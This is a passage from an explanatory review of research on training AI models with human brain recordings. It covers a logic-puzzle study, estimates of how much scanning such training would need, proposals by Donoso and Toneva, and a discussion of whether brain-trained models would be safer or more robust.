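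The models' new arrangement of objects resembled WordNet, a database of how word meanings are related. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it also suggests that researchers could train a model directly on WordNet's relations, which would be cheaper. Brain data would have to work better than this method to be worth the cost.

### How new is the logic study?

Xiao and colleagues call their work a "pioneering demonstration" that cognitive brain signals can directly improve an AI model's performance on a task. Whether this is accurate depends on what counts as a cognitive signal.

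| Work | What the people or animals were doing | What improved in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mice looking at photographs | Classifying noisy or altered images |
| Schwartz and colleagues | People reading a novel | Predicting brain activity, with language scores nearly unchanged |
| Moussa and colleagues | People listening to stories | Speech tasks, especially those that involve meaning |
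| Chen and colleagues | People looking at pictures of objects | Learning categories from one example |
| Merlin and Toneva | People reading stories | Language tests, compared with control models |
| Xiao and colleagues | People solving logic puzzles | Judging logical conclusions |

The claim is wrong in the broad sense, because understanding a story is also a cognitive activity, and Moussa and colleagues had already used brain recordings of people doing it to improve speech models. They claimed to be the first to show substantial gains on later tasks from brain data in speech, language or vision, but the mouse experiment had improved image classification under noise five years earlier.

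Brain data had also improved text models before the logic study. Merlin and Toneva cite 2025 work by Negi and colleagues, who used it to improve language models' performance on later tasks. Researchers had also tried brain data from moral reasoning, a more demanding kind of judgement, in the 2024 study.

None of the earlier experiments described here used recordings of people reasoning to make a language model reason more accurately. Xiao and colleagues draw roughly this distinction, citing earlier experiments on vision, speech and text and presenting brain signals from reasoning as their own addition.

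### Stronger models make fewer usable mistakes

The method needs puzzles that the model gets wrong and at least one scanned person gets right. The strongest model in the study missed only two puzzles. Leading models in late 2026 are far more capable than any of the ten in the study, so they would probably make few or no mistakes on puzzles this simple.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the need for scans grows. Suppose the researchers want *k* usable errors from each person. If the model's accuracy is *a* and the person solves a share *h* of the puzzles that the model misses, the number of puzzles required is:

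N = k / ((1 − a) × h)

The table uses *k* = 20 (about 15 seconds in the scanner for each puzzle) and *h* = 0.864 (the average accuracy of the ten people).

| Model's accuracy | Puzzles needed | Scanning time per person |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4% (Llama2-7B-Chat) | about 80 | 20 minutes |
| 97.1% (Llama3.3-70B-Instruct) | about 800 | 3.4 hours |
| 99% | about 2,300 | 10 hours |
| 99.9% | about 23,000 | 96 hours |

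These estimates are probably too low, because people are likely to struggle with some of the same puzzles as the model. Running the model first and scanning people mainly on the puzzles it gets wrong would save a lot of time. But a newer model would make different mistakes, so the recordings might soon become much less useful.

Xiao and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that the most advanced models struggled with some simple reasoning problems. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the evidence doesn't show that today's leading models make enough errors for the method to work.

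The results do not rule out a benefit for a model that is better than people overall. Several models in the study were more accurate than the average person before training and still improved with brain data. A person who is less accurate than the model overall can still be useful by solving a puzzle that the model misses.

It is less clear how the benefit changes with model size. Moussa and colleagues found that brain-tuning helped speech models less when the models were larger and the amount of brain data stayed the same, or when they reduced the data. Their models were much smaller than the language models in the logic study, so the same trend may not hold, but it is a reason to doubt that brain data from ten people and 70 puzzles would do much for a very large model.

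Access is another obstacle, because both methods in the logic study require reading and changing a model's internal numbers. Outside researchers can do this with models whose parameters are public. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, only the company or someone it gives access to could try either method.

Brain data may be more promising for small models that cost less to run, as Xiao and colleagues also suggest. The experiments with HuBERT and CLIP support this idea, since brain-trained models rivalled larger ones. But brain scans would still have to compete with representations from larger models, which are much cheaper to obtain.

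### Harder problems need different recordings

Researchers would need harder problems to challenge a stronger model, and people would take longer to solve them. If a problem took ten minutes, one averaged pattern of brain activity would mix signals from reading, false starts, checking and the decisive step.

fMRI could separate a minute spent reading from a minute spent calculating, but it is too slow to separate two inferences made within a second of each other. MEG is much faster. Schwartz and colleagues used MEG recordings from a device that took 1,000 measurements a second from 306 sensors. After averaging over periods of 25 milliseconds, they still had 6,120 values for each word, which lasted half a second. But MEG locates brain activity less precisely than fMRI, which matters for a method that relies on choosing the right regions.

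Xiao and colleagues present their method as a possible form of process supervision, which means training a model on the steps towards an answer as well as the answer itself. The method uses only one brain pattern for each puzzle, so it cannot yet supervise separate steps. Even with faster recordings, researchers who wanted to guide a model's written reasoning would have to decide which moment in a person's recording belongs with which sentence. The person may have solved the puzzle in a different order, or by a method that the model never uses.

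There are also few suitable recordings. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of how brain research could make AI safer, estimates that free archives hold about 100,000 hours of neural data. The largest share of those hours comes from electrodes placed inside the heads of people with epilepsy, often for a week at a time. Large fMRI datasets tend to cover either many people briefly or a few people at length. Moussa and colleagues used what they describe as the largest public fMRI dataset, which totals about 51 hours.

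Researchers may be able to get more from the recordings they have. Li and colleagues' network became much more resistant to noise when they used predictions of the mice's nerve cell responses instead of the raw responses. The predictions, made by a second network trained on the cells' responses to each image, leave out the random variation from one viewing to the next.

A similar predictor for reasoning could also supply targets for puzzles that nobody has solved in a scanner. But the mouse predictor learned from thousands of images in each experiment, and 70 puzzles seen once each are probably too few to train one for reasoning.

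### Plans for brain-trained models

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes using brain data much more widely, in training foundation models, which are the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, and published the proposal in January, five months before the logic study.

Donoso uses A(t) for people's observable actions, including text, speech and ratings, and B(t) for the brain activity behind them. Because every voluntary action begins in the brain, A(t) is part of B(t). A scanner gives an incomplete picture of brain activity, B*(t). Donoso's central hypothesis is that B*(t) contains useful information about thinking that never appears in A(t), such as why a person chose one word over another.

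Brain scans contain information that text does not, but it is hard to show that a model can learn something useful from that information that it couldn't learn more easily from another source. The logic study offers some evidence that it can, though its test with labels in place of scans may have been too weak to be conclusive.

Donoso accepts that scans are too scarce and expensive to replace text, and suggests saving them for the most valuable steps in training. One of the two proposed methods, reinforcement learning from human brain, is named after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model which answers they prefer. The other, chain of thought from human brain, would extend methods that rely on examples of people's step-by-step reasoning, but it would need recordings that fMRI is too slow to provide.

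The proposal covers four areas where Donoso sees weaknesses in current models: perception, values, planning and reasoning, and the forming of general concepts. The evidence for these weaknesses comes from studies published in 2025 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to what leading models in late 2026 still lack. Donoso also argues that old scans may become more useful as neuroscientists learn to find new signals in them. The logic study is a modest example of reusing old scans.

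Toneva wants to use brain-tuned models for a different purpose, to learn about the brain. In the June 2026 essay, Toneva compares AI models to the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Nobody designed a language model to test a theory of the brain, so researchers must first find out how it works. But they can inspect every part of a model and change it at will, which they can't do with an animal's brain.

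In one of Toneva's examples, models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. Longer words usually have more sounds, so a model that registers the number of letters can predict activity in a region that responds to the number of sounds. When Toneva's group removed the information about word length from a model, the model could no longer predict that activity. The researchers recognised the problem because they already knew a good deal about the auditory cortex. The regions involved in reasoning are less well understood, so a similar coincidence there would be harder to spot.

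A brain-tuned model meant to substitute for a brain succeeds if it resembles the brain more closely, whether or not it becomes more useful. The models in the logic study did not consistently predict brain activity better after training, so it is doubtful that they could serve this purpose. Toneva also prefers recordings of natural activities, such as listening to an audiobook, because these involve perception, memory and language at the same time. Solving logic puzzles is a much narrower task.

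Both plans require more data. Toneva writes that tuning a large model takes more brain recordings than a single study usually provides, and that the group is trying to combine smaller datasets from different people.

### Would training on brain data make AI safer?

Mineault and colleagues start from the observation that people are the only known beings with general intelligence, and that they can cooperate and usually cope well with unfamiliar situations. If researchers could identify the brain properties that make this possible, they might be able to build them into AI. Fine-tuning on brain data is one of eight approaches the survey considers.

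They expect fine-tuning to help with two safety problems, robustness (responding safely to unexpected inputs) and specification (getting a system to do what people mean instead of following their words too literally). A model that represents the world as people do should need fewer examples to understand what someone wants and generalise to new situations in a more human way. Its mistakes might then be easier to anticipate.

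The evidence on robustness is mixed. Mineault and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation, using a network that resists adversarial examples in place of the brain. They trained some networks to copy only its answers and others to match its internal activity as well. With the smallest set of training data, the first group was right 45% of the time under attack and the second 62%. Ordinary adversarial training reached 68%. Adding the internal activity to adversarial training gained at most one more percentage point, and they estimate that roughly doubling the computing power could gain as much.

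They then repeated the experiment with more realistic images and added noise to the internal activity. The benefit shrank as the noise increased and eventually disappeared. This is a serious problem for methods based on fMRI, because single-trial fMRI signals are very noisy. Mineault and colleagues see only limited scope for brain data to improve robustness directly, though they hope that understanding the brain better will inspire new methods. They also criticise earlier studies for comparing brain-trained networks mostly with undefended ones.

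Brains may not be the best model to copy for this kind of robustness. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a way to measure how much tiny changes to an image can disturb individual sites in a late stage of the primate visual system. As the title suggests, adversarially trained networks may already be as robust by this measure. People still recognise the altered images, so human robustness may come from something other than the stability of individual sites.

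Another objection is that people are not especially safe. Mineault and colleagues raise it themselves, citing war, prejudice and how easily people can be manipulated. They propose copying only selected properties of the brain, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate.

Selecting the right properties is easier for logic than for values. Xiao and colleagues could keep only the recordings of people who had reached the correct conclusion. Moral and political questions have no agreed answers, so researchers would have to decide whose brain activity to use as a target. Donoso hopes brain data could capture values people's ratings miss. But a scan could also record impulses a person would reject on reflection, whereas a rating at least records a judgement the person chose to give.

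Mineault and colleagues recount a related argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested in 2014 that a whole-brain emulation, a detailed simulation of an entire human brain, might inherit human motives and be easier for people to understand. They note that it might also inherit aggression and a desire for power. Neither point applies to the logic study, because it used a few hundred values from each person's brain scan for each puzzle, and people reveal very little about what they care about when they solve logic puzzles.

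Few studies have directly tested the claim that brain-trained models would be safer. Merlin and Toneva mention it as one reason for interest in the field, but their experiments measure language ability. The 2024 study of moral reasoning came closer to testing it, but its brain data did not improve on labels.

The logic study overlaps with the safety argument only on robustness. Mineault and colleagues count good performance on unfamiliar inputs as part of robustness, and the models trained on brain data did better on puzzles with new names, reordered premises and more steps. This improvement also makes the models more capable, which does not necessarily make them safer. Mineault and colleagues prefer proposals that improve safety without greatly increasing what a system can do. To test for a safety benefit, researchers would need to compare how models with and without brain training handle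 inputs such as harmful requests and ambiguous instructions, after both had received the usual safety training.
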